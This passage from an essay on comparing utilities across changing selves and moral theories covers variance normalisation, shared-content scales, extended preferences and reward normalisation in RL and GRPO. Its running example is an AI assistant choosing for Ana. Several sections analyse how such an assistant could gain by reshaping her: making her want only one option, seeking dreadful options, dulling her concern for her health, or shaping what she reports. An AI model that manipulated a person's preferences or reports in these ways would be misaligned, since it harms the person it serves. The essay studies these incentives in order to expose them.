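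4. If we know nothing that distinguishes the options, k is the same for every pair. The function's total chance of changing the decision is then proportional to the sum of |w(A) − w(B)| over all pairs.
5. Each time w changes the decision, it gains w(A) − w(B) by its own standard. Multiplying the chance by the gain makes its expected gain proportional to the sum of (w(A) − w(B))² over all pairs, which is proportional to its variance.

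We should equalise the average difference between two options if an equal say means an equal chance of changing the decision, and the variance if it means an equal expected gain. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer the second meaning because how much a theory wins by matters as well as how often it wins. They tentatively conclude that equalising the variance is the best of these rules, because it is the only one that both of their arguments support.

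For Ana, the choice between these definitions makes no difference:

| What the rule equalises | For u | For v | One unit of v in units of u | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 3.90 | 4.15 | 0.94 | C: country town |
| Average distance from the median | 3.25 | 3.75 | 0.87 | C: country town |
| Average difference between two options | 5.50 | 5.83 | 0.94 | C: country town |
| Range | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | C: country town |

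The theorem is partly circular, as its authors acknowledge. Comparing the expected gains of two functions requires a common unit, and the proof measures each rule's gains in the unit that rule supplies. Variance normalisation is therefore the only rule that gives equal gains by its own measure. That is a reasonable consistency requirement, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks the musician really does care more than the gardener.

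The theorem also describes influence on average, before anyone knows which other functions are involved. Ana's assistant knows there are only two functions, and the country town wins by enough that a small extra weight on either wouldn't change the result.

### Choosing the weights on the options

Variance depends on how many options there are of each kind. Adding copies of any single outcome would never change the assistant's choice for Ana, but adding copies of two outcomes can. If there were seven identical chamber groups and seven identical country towns, one unit of v would be worth 0.79 units of u, and the city orchestra would narrowly win. If there were 200 orchestras and 200 chamber groups, the farm would win. Much of the musician's variance would then come from the difference between orchestras and chamber groups, which the gardener doesn't care about, and the musician would have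 less influence over the other comparisons.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose taking the weights from the decision-maker's fundamental prior, the probabilities she would assign to options before seeing any evidence. Splitting one farm into two identical farms would then leave the variance unchanged if the prior divided the original farm's probability between them. The proof of the theorem assumes that each option's availability is independent of the others', which is false for near-duplicates. If Ana can move to one farm, she can probably also move to the one next door.

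They also recommend a "broad" version of the rule, which uses the average variance over all the sets of options the person might face. A "narrow" version calculates a new scale for each decision, which can make choices go round in circles. Suppose someone has credence 0.4 in theory R and 0.3 in each of S and T:

| Option | R | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 1 | 0 |

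When only two options are available, any narrow rule picks the one that theories with more total credence rank higher. Y therefore beats X by 0.7 to 0.3, Z beats Y by 0.7 to 0.3, and X beats Z by 0.6 to 0.4. A narrow rule also can't take into account that a decision matters more under one theory than under another. For example, telling a small lie may be a trivial matter for a utilitarian but a serious one for a Kantian.

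The measure matters even more when the agent can affect which options exist. The factory job that would ruin Ana's hearing scores −10 under u and 0 under v. Adding it, with equal weight on all five options, raises the standard deviation of u to 7.38 and lowers that of v to 4.00. One unit of v is then worth 1.84 units of u, and the farm wins, as it did under zero-one. An assistant that recalculates the scale would again gain by finding the factory, because its best available total, measured from the functions' means, rises from 0.24 to 1.34.

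Variance has an advantage over zero-one here because it depends on how likely each option is. If the factory has less than about 4% of the weight and the original four outcomes share the rest equally, the country town still wins. Under zero-one, the factory has its full effect however small its weight. But variance squares the deviations, so a bad enough option matters even if it is unlikely. A factory with a utility of −50 under u would make the farm win even with only 1% of the weight.

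A fixed prior removes the incentive to look for terrible options, as a fixed list does for zero-one. Using up-to-date probabilities would restore it, because they shift with what the agent learns and does. But somebody has to estimate the spread of each function over every decision the agent might ever face. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that this would be hard in practice, and reply that they are describing what makes a decision correct, not a procedure for making it. A developer needs a procedure, and also has to decide whose prior to use if the musician's and the gardener's differ.

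### Adding a zero

Equalizing variance sets only the unit, so scoring by the resulting person still needs a zero point. An obvious choice is to set each function's mean to zero, which turns utilities into z-scores. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention this step only as a convenience, since it makes no difference to the sums they are interested in.

Giving every utility function the same variance makes a large difference to scoring by the resulting person. The orchestra scores 0.96, the chamber group 0.71, the country town 0.30 and the farm 1.51, so the assistant turns Ana into a gardener. Adding a constant to v cannot change this. The farm scores highest because the gardener dislikes half the list, which puts her favourite outcome further above her average. Adding a second, identical farm to the list raises her average and reverses the decision, because the orchestra then scores 1.17 and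 the farm 1.12.

This rule favours single-minded people. With n equally weighted options, the highest possible z-score is √(n − 1), reached when a person wants only one option and is indifferent between the rest. That is 1.73 for four options and almost 10 for a hundred. Under this rule, an assistant with a long list of options would therefore do best by making Ana want only one of them and then giving it to her.

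### A say for someone who may never exist

If the assistant uses a fixed-weight sum instead, equal variance gives the gardener as much say as the musician. A person's credences in moral theories don't depend on what that person does, but the probability that Ana will have the gardener's preferences is zero if the assistant does nothing and one if it changes her. If the assistant used the probabilities from doing nothing as weights, only the musician's preferences would count. Giving each version half the weight is a separate moral choice, which the theorem doesn't justify.

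Letting the weights vary with the action has its own drawback, because it can violate the weak Pareto principle, which says that if every theory ranks one option above another, the overall ranking should too. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, show this for many ways of combining theories. In their example, a robot in a burning hospital can save either a patient or a large stock of insulin. The robot can't reliably predict how many lives the insulin would save, so they give utilitarianism less weight when judging that action. They consider the resulting violations acceptable because the weights reflect how reliable each theory's judgement is. Violations are harder to accept when the agent changes the weights by changing the person, as it does when it scores by the resulting person. Scoring this way can lead an agent to influence someone even though all her versions would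 rather be left alone.

As under zero-one, each extra version of Ana we count reduces the musician's share of the total weight. Keeping the combined weight of the possible new versions fixed would prevent this, but somebody would have to decide what that weight should be.

The rule does remove one bad incentive. The assistant can't raise the farm's score by making the gardener want everything ten times as intensely, because dividing by σ cancels the increase. For the same reason, the rule magnifies faint preferences as much as zero-one does.

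The gardener has a good claim to a say if Ana has already become one or was going to anyway. If the gardener would exist only because the assistant created her, nobody loses out when the assistant ignores her. But the musician already exists, and she loses something when the assistant gives half her say to the gardener.

### Variance voting in reinforcement learning

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, turned the rule into a training method. Philosophers had mostly considered single choices, whereas a trained agent takes many small steps. The method learns a function Qᵢ(s, a) for each moral theory i, which predicts how much value the theory will see in total if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the compromise policy. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

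Σᵢ Cᵢ (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / √(σᵢ² + ε)

Cᵢ is the credence in theory i, and μᵢ(s) is the average of Qᵢ over the actions available in state s. The variance σᵢ² is an average over the states the agent visits, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Ecoffet and Lehman tested the method in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit between one and ten people unless the agent intervenes. The agent split its credence between a utilitarian theory, which counted everyone harmed, and a deontological theory, which counted only harm that the agent caused. In the simplest world, the agent could divert the trolley towards one bystander, and it needed less credence in utilitarianism to do so when more people were on the main track.

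In a second world, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley (−1 for the utilitarian theory, −4 for the deontological one), divert the trolley towards two people (−2 and −1), or let it hit the X people ahead (−X and 0). With similar credences in the two theories, the agent chose the compromise of diverting the trolley. A rival method, which gives the theories a fixed supply of votes, almost never did so.

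The predictions have to be based on the compromise policy that the agent will follow. When Ecoffet and Lehman used ordinary Q-learning, each theory's predictions were instead based on the agent following that theory alone from then on. In a world where a guard protected the large man, the agent often lied to the guard and then didn't push the man. This was worse than doing nothing by the deontological standard and no better by the utilitarian one.

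They also encountered the factory problem. They added a "doomsday" action worth −300 to the utilitarian theory and −10 to the deontological one. The agent never chose this action, but adding it made the agent stop diverting the trolley in many cases. If we treat this as a single decision with ten people on the track, the utilitarian theory's preference for diverting shrinks to 0.06 standard deviations, while the deontological theory's preference against it is 0.22. Removing options that every theory dislikes would help in this world. But the doomsday option would remain if the agent had even a tiny credence in a third theory that favored it.

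Another difficulty is that the variances depend on the agent's policy, which determines the states it visits. Ecoffet and Lehman construct a case with two equally credible theories that disagree about the first step. If the agent goes one way, the variances are 1,252 and 1,300, which makes the other way look better. If it switches, the variances swap and the first way looks better, so training never settles. Ana's assistant could get stuck in the same way. Once she lives on a farm, most decisions may be about soil and seeds, which matter to the gardener but not to the musician. The variance of v would then rise and each unit of v would count for less, which could make the orchestra look better again.

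The method didn't become standard even for moral uncertainty. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) also plan over sequences of actions with several moral theories, but they use a procedure called hypothetical retrospection instead of variance voting. They apply it to a case about whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it.

### The same arithmetic in language models

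Developers who train language models on several rewards have recently adopted a similar calculation for practical reasons. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, the model writes several responses to a prompt. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. When there are several rewards, developers usually add them up before this step, so the reward with the largest variance dominates.

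In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) divide each reward by its own standard deviation before adding the rewards together. They prove that, with K uncorrelated rewards and very large groups, each reward then has a correlation of 1/√K with the training signal, whatever its original scale. They tested this by training small models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. In one example, a Llama model trained with ordinary GRPO returned simple English instead of Japanese and scored 0.99 for readability. Across the test set, a language model judge preferred that model's translations to the untrained model's 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% when the rewards were normalised separately.

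In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) use the same step and then normalise again across the whole training batch. Their method outperformed GRPO on tool use, mathematics and coding. They also found that a model may concentrate on whichever reward is easiest to obtain, even when developers give a harder one more weight, so equal variance doesn't ensure that the model does equally well on every reward. As one remedy, they tested giving the easier reward only when the harder one reaches a threshold.

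These methods calculate a new scale for each prompt, so they are narrow in Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' sense. Later papers report some of the weaknesses the philosophers discussed. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that dividing by the standard deviation makes rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 look much like rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. In its test, training improved faster without the division. *Plan-R1* (2025), on planning safe vehicle trajectories, warns that rescaling by variance can distort training when the size of a reward expresses its priority. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), on agents that care for people with dementia, similarly objects that GDPO treats safety as just one of five rewards.

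The measure is also unstable, because it consists of whatever responses the model currently tends to write. *K-Score* (2026) notes that normalising with running averages becomes a problem when the model's learning changes the distribution of rewards. Once a model earns a particular reward almost every time, that reward's standard deviation is close to zero, and dividing by it turns trivial differences between responses into large ones.

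## Comparing utilities through what both versions share

Rules based on range or variance use only the spread of a utility function's values over the options, so they treat a weak preference like a strong one. Another way to set the scale is to find something that matters equally to both versions of the person and measure everything else against it. For example, the musician and the gardener disagree about orchestras and farms, but both want to avoid migraines. If they want this equally, avoiding a migraine can serve as the common unit.

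Suppose Ana could have monthly migraines in any of her four possible lives, and that each version minds them to the same degree in all four. The musician finds the chamber group with migraines as good as the country town without them. She gives the chamber group 9 and the country town 6, so migraines lower her utility by 3 units of u. The gardener finds the farm with migraines as good as a 70% chance of the farm and a 30% chance of a musical career, both without migraines. The farm with migraines therefore gets 7, which means migraines lower her utility by 3 units of v. If we stipulate that migraines are equally bad for both versions, one unit of v equals one unit of u, and the country town has the highest equal-weight sum.

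A gardener who minded migraines more or less, compared with how much she wanted the farm, would get a different result:

| Cost of migraines to the gardener, in units of v | One unit of v in units of u | A | B | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 10 | 9 | 13.5 | 15 | D: remote farm |
| 3 | 1.0 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 10 | C: country town |
| 5 | 0.6 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 6 | A: city orchestra |

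This method works better than zero-one for a version of Ana who only slightly prefers living on a farm. Migraines might lower her utility by 50 units of v, because almost everything matters more to her than where she lives. One unit of v would then equal 0.06 units of u, and her preference for the farm would add 0.6 to the farm's total instead of 10.

It fails if she is placid about everything, including migraines. She might then report the same 3 units as the first gardener, and the stipulation would inflate all her preferences together. Two shared items can also give different conversion rates between u and v. If losing touch with her sister lowers the musician's utility by 4 units of u and the gardener's by 2 units of v, one unit of v equals 2 units of u by that measure but 1 unit by the migraines. At least one of the two must matter more to one version than to the other, and the gambles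 don't show which.

### How many shared items the scale needs

The migraines fix the unit of v but not its zero. Pettigrew considers three ways of using shared content. They differ in what the two selves must share and in how much of the scale the shared content fixes.

The first, the fixed points solution, adapts a proposal by the philosopher Jacob Ross about moral theories. Someone may be unsure which of several rights-based theories is correct, though all of them agree about outcomes in which nobody's rights are violated. She can choose two of these outcomes that no theory is indifferent between and give each one the same value on every theory. These two shared values fix the unit and the zero of each theory's scale, just as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the Celsius scale.

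Pettigrew objects that when we compare different people, we can't be sure that any two outcomes have the same value for both. Two people may both think it unimportant whether the tree outside their front door is an ash or an oak, but what is unimportant to one needn't have the same utility as what is unimportant to the other. The same problem affects Bykvist's suggestion to set the zero at things a person is indifferent to. The comparison looks easier between one person's earlier and later selves. When Aneri joins the police and comes to value conformity, she presumably still likes chocolate ice cream and lemon sorbet as much as she did before.

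But utilities apply primarily to complete outcomes, which specify everything the person cares about, including her job. Once Aneri values conformity more, every complete outcome that involves conformity rises in value and every other one falls, so none keeps its old value. The utility of a less detailed outcome, such as eating chocolate ice cream, changes too, because it is an average over the lives in which she might eat it. Before she chooses, that average covers both jobs. Afterwards she knows she is a police officer, and she likes that life slightly more than she used to like the idea of conservation work. The utility of eating chocolate ice cream has therefore risen, even if it tastes just as good as before.

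The difference that the flavour makes to an otherwise identical life may have stayed the same. The fixed interval solution equates such differences, as the migraine example did. One shared difference is enough for a fixed-weight sum, but Pettigrew's own rule also needs a zero.

Pettigrew settles on a third proposal, the matching intervals solution. A person compares how much her liking for one outcome has changed with how much more she used to like one outcome than another. For example, Aneri might judge that the value she places on being a police officer who eats chocolate ice cream has risen by as much as the earlier difference in value between that outcome and being a police officer who eats vanilla. Two such judgements, each about a different outcome, fix both the unit and the zero.

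In Ana's case, suppose the gardener judges that her liking for the farm has risen by the gap she used to feel between the chamber group and the farm. That gap was 9 units of u, and the farm used to score 0, so it now scores 9 on the musician's scale. She also judges that her liking for the orchestra has fallen by the gap she used to feel between the orchestra and the farm, so it drops from 10 to 0. These two judgments fix the zero of v and make one unit of v worth 0.9 units of u. Scoring each outcome by the preferences of the resulting person gives 10 for the orchestra and 9 for the farm, so the assistant should leave her a musician. The equal-weight sum selects the country town, which scores 10.5, against 10 for the orchestra and 9 each for the chamber group and the farm.

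Adding a constant to v no longer has any effect, because the two judgements restore the original zero. But a small error in the first judgement does affect the result. If the farm had risen by 11 units, scoring by the resulting person would favour turning Ana into a gardener.

Pettigrew considers the method reasonable because people only have to compare differences in intensity, not introspect the absolute intensity of a desire. But one of those differences is between an earlier self and a later one, so each judgement already compares selves. The method reduces the comparisons we need to two, but we still need an explanation of what makes those two correct. Someone who doubted that we could compare the gardener's love of the farm with the musician's love of the orchestra would also doubt that we could tell how much Ana's liking for the farm had risen.

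The timing of the judgement also matters. The gardener can make it only after the assistant has changed her, and the musician has to predict it. R. A. Briggs raised the problem of comparing utilities across one person's selves in *Transformative Experience and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2015). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that a transformative experience teaches people what it is like, which they couldn't have known otherwise, and changes their core preferences. Only someone who understands both sets of preferences can match intervals between them. The person lacks that understanding before the experience, but may have it afterwards if she remembers accurately how much she used to care.

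### Averaging the selves in each life

Pettigrew needs the zero because of how the theory treats choices that alter which selves will exist. A state s is a complete course of events, including the utility function the person has at each time. The value of a state, and then the value of an act a, are:

U(s) = Σᵢ α(s, i) × U(s, i)

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(s), summed over all states s

U(s, i) is the utility that the person's self at time i in state s gives to that state, and α(s, i) is the weight of that self. The weights in each state add up to 1, but they can differ between states. P(s | a) is the probability the person now gives to s if she does a, so only her present beliefs count. Her other selves can't complain about this, since her present beliefs are her best attempt to get at the truth, but they could complain if she used only her present desires.

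Suppose we keep Ana's original numbers and give the musician weight α and the gardener 1 − α in any life that contains both. The orchestra scores 10, since no gardener exists in that life. The farm scores 10(1 − α), because the musician exists at the start of that life and gives it 0. So the orchestra scores higher whenever the musician has any weight. The musician's dread of the farm lowers the farm's score, but the gardener's dislike of orchestras has no effect on the orchestra's. This treats the existing Ana better than scoring by the resulting person does, but only on this choice of scale. If v is doubled, the farm scores higher whenever α is below one half.

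The argument for averaging starts from the principle that a compromise between several sets of attitudes shouldn't be further from any of them than necessary. Pettigrew calls this the principle of minimal mutilation. If we measure distance in the ordinary geometric way, every compromise that isn't a weighted average has an alternative that is closer to every self's attitudes, and no weighted average does. The argument assumes that the utilities are already on one scale, and it doesn't determine the weights.

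Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that this leaves the theory with little practical guidance. Fernando can bind himself now to give a tenth of his pension to charity, though he knows that once he retires he'll want to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew suggests, though not as a requirement of rationality, giving more weight to selves who are psychologically closer to the present one, so Fernando should bind himself. Burri also imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity later. By the same reasoning, she should commit to the portraits, although one could reasonably give more weight to the morally better preference. An assistant choosing on Ana's behalf would have the same freedom to set the weights, but less right to use it than someone choosing for themselves.

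The rule has another weakness, which Pettigrew calls instability. Its recommendations can depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. In one example, Maura and Noni are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington*, which is either a biopic or a political drama. Staying at home is worth 0 to both. Maura gives the biopic 3 and the drama −5, and is 75% sure it's the biopic. Noni gives the biopic −5 and the drama 3, and is 75% sure it's the drama. Each expects a utility of 1 from going, so if we average their utilities for "seeing *Washington*", they should go. But if we average their utilities for each kind of film, both kinds score −1, and they should stay at home. The same can happen with one person's successive selves when their beliefs change along with their tastes.

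Pettigrew's answer is to describe outcomes in enough detail to specify everything that any past, present or possible future self cares about. A person choosing between two careers might manage this, but it's much harder for an assistant that can produce many versions of Ana, because each version may care about something new. For example, if the assistant could make her a sailor, it might have to specify the sailing weather before it could compare the orchestra with the farm.

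### Preferring to be someone else

The methods so far need the two versions to share an attitude towards something like migraines. Harsanyi's empathetic preferences, which date from 1953, would supply a much broader shared attitude, a single ranking of everybody's possible lives. These preferences are about being a particular person, with that person's tastes, in particular circumstances. Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, calls them extended preferences. They would give all those lives a common zero as well as a common unit.

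Ana would ask whether she prefers playing in the city orchestra with a musician's tastes to working on the farm with a gardener's tastes. Both lives satisfy the person living them, so her answer could break the tie between A and D.

Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, defend extended preferences against the charge that they make no sense. One person cannot be another, so it may seem that nobody can have preferences about being someone else. The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve suggested in 2014 that we imagine someone with severe amnesia and ask which person she would rather learn she was. On this reading, extended preferences make sense only if someone with one set of tastes could turn out to be someone with very different tastes, which some theories of personal identity rule out. Greaves and Lederman reply that amnesia is unnecessary.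 People can prefer being someone else while knowing who they are, just as a sick person can prefer being well while knowing that she is sick.

The difficulty is that people's extended preferences differ. Harsanyi thought these preferences would agree once the descriptions included the causes of each person's tastes. Greaves and Lederman answer with an example from the philosopher John Broome. Olga values understanding more than money, and Neil values money more. Olga would rather be an academic who loves academic work than a banker who loves banking, and Neil would rather be the banker. Describing the upbringing that produced each taste doesn't remove the disagreement, because Olga and Neil still judge the fuller descriptions by their own values.

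So somebody has to combine the conflicting extended preferences into one ranking of how well off people are, and this can produce a circle. Suppose that in one world Olga is an academic and Neil a banker, as each of them wants, and that in a second world they have each other's jobs. Four comparisons could then hold:

1. Olga is better off in the first world than in the second, because she prefers it.
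2. Olga in the second world is better off than Neil in the first, because everyone would rather be her.
3. Neil is better off in the first world than in the second, because he prefers it.
4. Neil in the second world is better off than Olga in the first, because everyone would rather be him.

Each life is then better than the next, and the last is better than the first. The natural way to avoid this cycle is to require everyone to accept each person's own ranking of that person's possible lives, which Harsanyi called the principle of acceptance. Greaves and Lederman argue that a defender of extended preferences then has three options, all bad.

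The defender can admit that the principle is false, since Olga may think so little of a banker's desires that, if she had to have them, she would want them frustrated. The resulting ranking can then conflict with the view it was meant to rescue, that a person's life goes better when her own preferences are satisfied.

Another option is to say that fully informed and rational people would never prefer one life to another that is at least as good. If people like Olga and Neil can still disagree when they are fully informed and rational, any two lives they rank in opposite orders must be incomparable. In a population the size of a country, some people will disagree about almost any pair of lives, so hardly any pairs will be comparable.

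Finally, the defender can insist that rational people's extended preferences match the facts about well-being exactly, which makes everyone agree. But this is circular, because those facts were supposed to come from the preferences. Greaves and Lederman compare it to explaining why 1 + 1 = 2 by saying that rational people believe it, and then counting people as rational only if they believe mathematical truths. One person's ideal preferences would also depend on everyone else's, even if that person didn't care about the others.

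In a note, Greaves and Lederman suggest that a person whose preferences change could count as a series of separate individuals, so a method that works for different people would also work for Ana. The failures of such methods would apply to her too. Like Olga, the musician might say she would want someone to drag her back to the orchestra if she ever became a gardener. Asking the musician for her extended preferences would then give the musician's answer, asking the gardener would give the gardener's, and the assistant would again have to choose between them.

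Greaves and Lederman recommend two other approaches to anyone who still thinks well-being consists in satisfied preferences. One uses only the structure of each person's ranking, as zero-one does. The other assumes there are basic facts about how strongly people want things, which is close to Pettigrew's view.

One could also look for a standard that people with different values could accept, instead of the true comparison. Voorhoeve (2006), in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, sets two requirements for a public standard of welfare in a pluralistic society. As far as is reasonable, each person should recognise it as covering what she wants for herself, weighted by how much she cares about each thing, and it shouldn't endorse any one view of welfare as better than the others. These requirements are hard to meet together when preferences change. A musician who thinks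 a life without music is a loss won't recognise a standard on which becoming a contented gardener leaves her just as well off, but a standard that counts the change as a loss endorses her current view of welfare over the one she would hold as a gardener.

### Shared content between moral theories

Ross's method has had more success with moral theories, where people can state exactly what two theories have in common. Suppose someone is certain that pleasure is valuable but unsure whether beauty is. The philosopher Christian Tarsney argues that a given pleasure has the same value whether or not beauty has value, so pleasure can serve as the common unit.

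Riedener (2021), in *Uncertain Values*, agrees with the comparison but doubts Tarsney's explanation of it. If only pleasure is in fact valuable, it's unclear what would make it true that pleasure would have exactly the same value if beauty were valuable too. The explanation also covers only theories that share content, and Tarsney accepts that these may be few.

Riedener argues that some comparisons must still hold. Imagine someone who is 99% sure that animal welfare matters and gives 1% credence to the view that only human welfare does. She can either give a million mammals long, happy lives and one person a hangnail, or spare the person the hangnail and leave the animals to long lives of torture. She should clearly help the animals, although that option is worse on the human-only view. If any such judgement is right, and judgements of this kind obey the usual axioms, then some comparisons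 of value between theories follow.

Riedener explains these comparisons by how a reasonable person forms beliefs, an account called constructivism. Three norms do most of the work:

- Simplicity: other things equal, prefer a simpler set of beliefs. Believing that pleasure has the same value on both theories is simpler than believing it would be worth 113.27 times as much if beauty mattered.
- Conservatism: when new evidence arrives, change your beliefs as little as possible. Someone who comes to suspect that beauty has value has no reason to revise what she thinks about pleasure.
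- Coherence: prefer beliefs that support each other, including beliefs about why you might have been wrong.

Coherence can help compare theories even when they share little. Suppose someone who has always valued only pleasure begins to suspect that what matters is keeping promises and not harming people. Both theories approve of acts of kindness, so simplicity suggests giving those acts the same value under both. But if she thinks she idolized kindness because she received so little of it as a child, she may have overrated it, and the disvalue of harming people is a better point of agreement. The comparison then depends partly on her history, and Riedener accepts that the right comparison can differ from person to person.

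An assistant could apply similar norms to Ana. Without other evidence, it seems reasonable to assume that a musician who takes up gardening still minds migraines as much as before. Riedener's norms help determine the right comparison between moral theories. But if Pettigrew is right that desires have real strengths, how much the gardener minds migraines is a fact about her, and the assumption that it hasn't changed may be false.

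Jennifer Carr, in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, considers proposals based on shared content promising but open to serious objections. Two theories may have nothing in common. If one values only happiness and the other only virtue, neither contains an exchange rate between happiness and virtue. Carr prefers to drop the theories and ask directly how much moral value each act might have, whatever its true source. That avoids comparing theories, but Ana's assistant can't do the same, because neither version of Ana has the correct preferences.

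Carr thinks a harder problem is that some theories may only rank options, without measuring how much better one is than another. Carr doubts that a plausible theory could be like this. Such a theory would rank giving $5,000 to a malaria charity above giving $4,999, and both above bombing a school, without implying that the second gap is larger than the first. Carr suggests representing such theories by a set of value functions instead of one.

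The same approach allows a range of exchange rates for Ana. If everything she shares with the gardener puts one unit of v between 0.9 and 1.1 units of u, the country town is the best option at every rate in that range. If the range runs from 0.7 to 1.5, the orchestra, the country town and the farm are each best at some rates. The assistant can then rule out only the chamber group, which is worse than the orchestra for the musician and no better for the gardener. Carr notes that rules for very imprecise values generally prohibit only options that are at least as bad as some alternative in every respect and worse in some.

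### A dollar as the common unit

In the comments on *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suggested that a dollar should have the same value according to every theory. Some theories place little value on money, though. If an extra dollar is worth almost nothing to the gardener, equating its value for both versions enormously scales up the rest of her preferences. Christiano therefore suggested using a broad basket of resources, such as a small slice of everything one owns.

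Armstrong replied that the value of an extra dollar reflects only a function's local properties, so two nearly identical functions can get very different weights, while zero-one normalization depends on the whole function. Christiano answered that a function's local and global properties are connected, because extra dollars bring diminishing returns, and that most real decisions concern small changes anyway.

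Christiano then noticed a worse problem. Satisfying a theory increases its weight, whereas the proposal had seemed attractive partly because it appeared to do the opposite. Suppose Ana's assistant splits $100 a month between music and gardening, giving the musician 60% of the say and the gardener 40%, and each version's utility is the logarithm of the money spent on her interest. If a version already gets x dollars, one more is worth 1/x to her, so the rule multiplies her utility by x. Starting from an even split, the best division is $60 for music and $40 for gardening. After the assistant recalculates the value of a dollar, the best division becomes $69 and $31, then $77 and $23, and gardening's share shrinks toward zero. If each version had half the say, any starting split would persist, including $99 to $1.

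Christiano still thought the proposal sensible for learning a person's values, though not for moral uncertainty. Whether it is sensible for Ana's assistant depends on whether the assistant also controls the money. If so, the assistant can increase either version's weight by spending more on her. A fixed rate, set once at a normal level of spending, would prevent this, but it would still assume that money matters equally to everyone at that level. A similar assumption in welfare economics is that an extra dollar adds the same well-being for each person whatever their wealth. Greaves and Lederman call that assumption highly implausible.

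### When the agent can change the shared item

An agent can also affect shared items other than money. Suppose the assistant teaches the gardener relaxation exercises, and her migraines bother her less, so that they lower her utility by 2 units of v instead of 3. Under the rule, migraines still count as equally bad for both versions, so one unit of v becomes worth 1.5 units of u. The farm then replaces the country town as the best outcome, even though the gardener doesn't want the farm any more than she did before. If the assistant teaches the musician the exercises instead, migraines lower her utility by 2 units of u and still lower the gardener's by 3 units of v, so the orchestra becomes the best outcome.

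The version that cares less about the shared item gets more weight. An agent that recalculates the scale therefore has a reason to make people indifferent to their health, or to their friends if friendship is the common measure. It may even do this through something people welcome, such as relaxation exercises. How much a person cares about the shared item can also change by accident. Gardening is physical work, so a musician who becomes a gardener might be more bothered by a bad back than she was before.

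The gardener's choices between gambles can't show which of her preferences has changed in strength. Before the exercises, the farm is worth 10 to her and avoiding migraines is worth 3. Afterwards, the figures are 10 and 2. She may mind migraines a third less, but the figures fit equally well if she minds them as much as before and wants the farm 50% more, since 15 to 3 is the same ratio as 10 to 2.

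Using several shared items helps to some extent. If only migraines have changed in importance relative to the farm, while sleep, good food and her sister matter as much as before, then how much she minds migraines has probably changed. If all four have shrunk by a third, this could be because her love of the farm has grown, which is the more natural conclusion, or because the agent dulled everything in her life except gardening. Disappointment could provide separate evidence, if desires affect feelings as Pettigrew describes. We could look at how upset she is when a migraine ruins a day or her sister cancels a visit, though the agent may be able to influence those reactions too.

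Asking Ana which things still matter to her as much as they used to has a similar weakness. *Constructive Alignment* points out that an agent's success in satisfying the preferences people express can't show whether it respected those preferences or shaped them. The assistant may also have shaped Ana's report that she minds migraines as much as ever. Under matching intervals, it would only have to persuade the gardener that she had never cared much for music. She would then remember the gap between the orchestra and the farm as small, and her new love of the farm would seem large in comparison.

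A developer could instead fix the exchange rate before the assistant acts, based on people who gave up music for gardening without any such assistant. If they typically mind migraines about as much, relative to how much they value a farm, as musicians do relative to how much they value an orchestra, the developer could use that ratio to set the scale for Ana. The assistant would gain nothing by changing how she feels about migraines, because that wouldn't change the rate. But this method still assumes that those people minded migraines equally before and after they changed, and the ratio could be wrong for Ana, whose change has a different cause.

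## Requiring that added constants make no difference

A developer who can't find the right zero for each version of Ana could choose an objective for which the zeros don't matter. Such an objective satisfies translation invariance, which requires that the agent's choice stay the same when we add a constant to any one of the functions it might end up serving. In Ana's table, the fixed-weight sum meets this requirement, but scoring by the resulting person doesn't. The requirement can also apply to agents that learn what people want while acting.

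### What comparisons reveal

Developers often learn a reward function by showing people pairs of options and asking which is better. The usual way to turn the answers into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each option a score R and assumes that

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(a) − R(b)))

If *a* scores one point more than *b*, people choose *a* about 73% of the time, and if it scores two points more, about 88%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 100 to every score changes none of the predictions. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) points out that the data therefore determine the scores only up to an added constant.

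Even that much requires a chain of comparisons linking every option to every other. According to the survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), the model then has a unique solution once we add a convention, such as making the scores sum to zero. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proves that if the comparisons fall into separate groups, each group has its own unknown constant. *ResponseRank* (2025) concludes that learned scores are comparable only between items connected by similar training comparisons. If people only compare poems with poems and recipes with recipes, their answers can't show whether a good poem should score higher than a good recipe.

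The musician's and the gardener's answers are separate groups in the same way, so a developer who learns from both women is left with two unknown constants.

In the Bradley-Terry model, a lead of one point always means a 73% chance of being chosen, but this gives the scores a common unit only if we assume that everyone's answers are equally noisy. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that if the noise can vary, we can multiply the scores and the noise by the same number without changing any prediction. If the gardener merely answered more consistently than the musician, her Bradley-Terry scores would be further apart, making it look as if she cared more. The paper recovers the unit and the zero by adding two anchors, which are fixed thresholds that a response's quality may or may not exceed. To use anchors for Ana, we would have to assume that a threshold such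 as "good enough" means the same to both versions of her.

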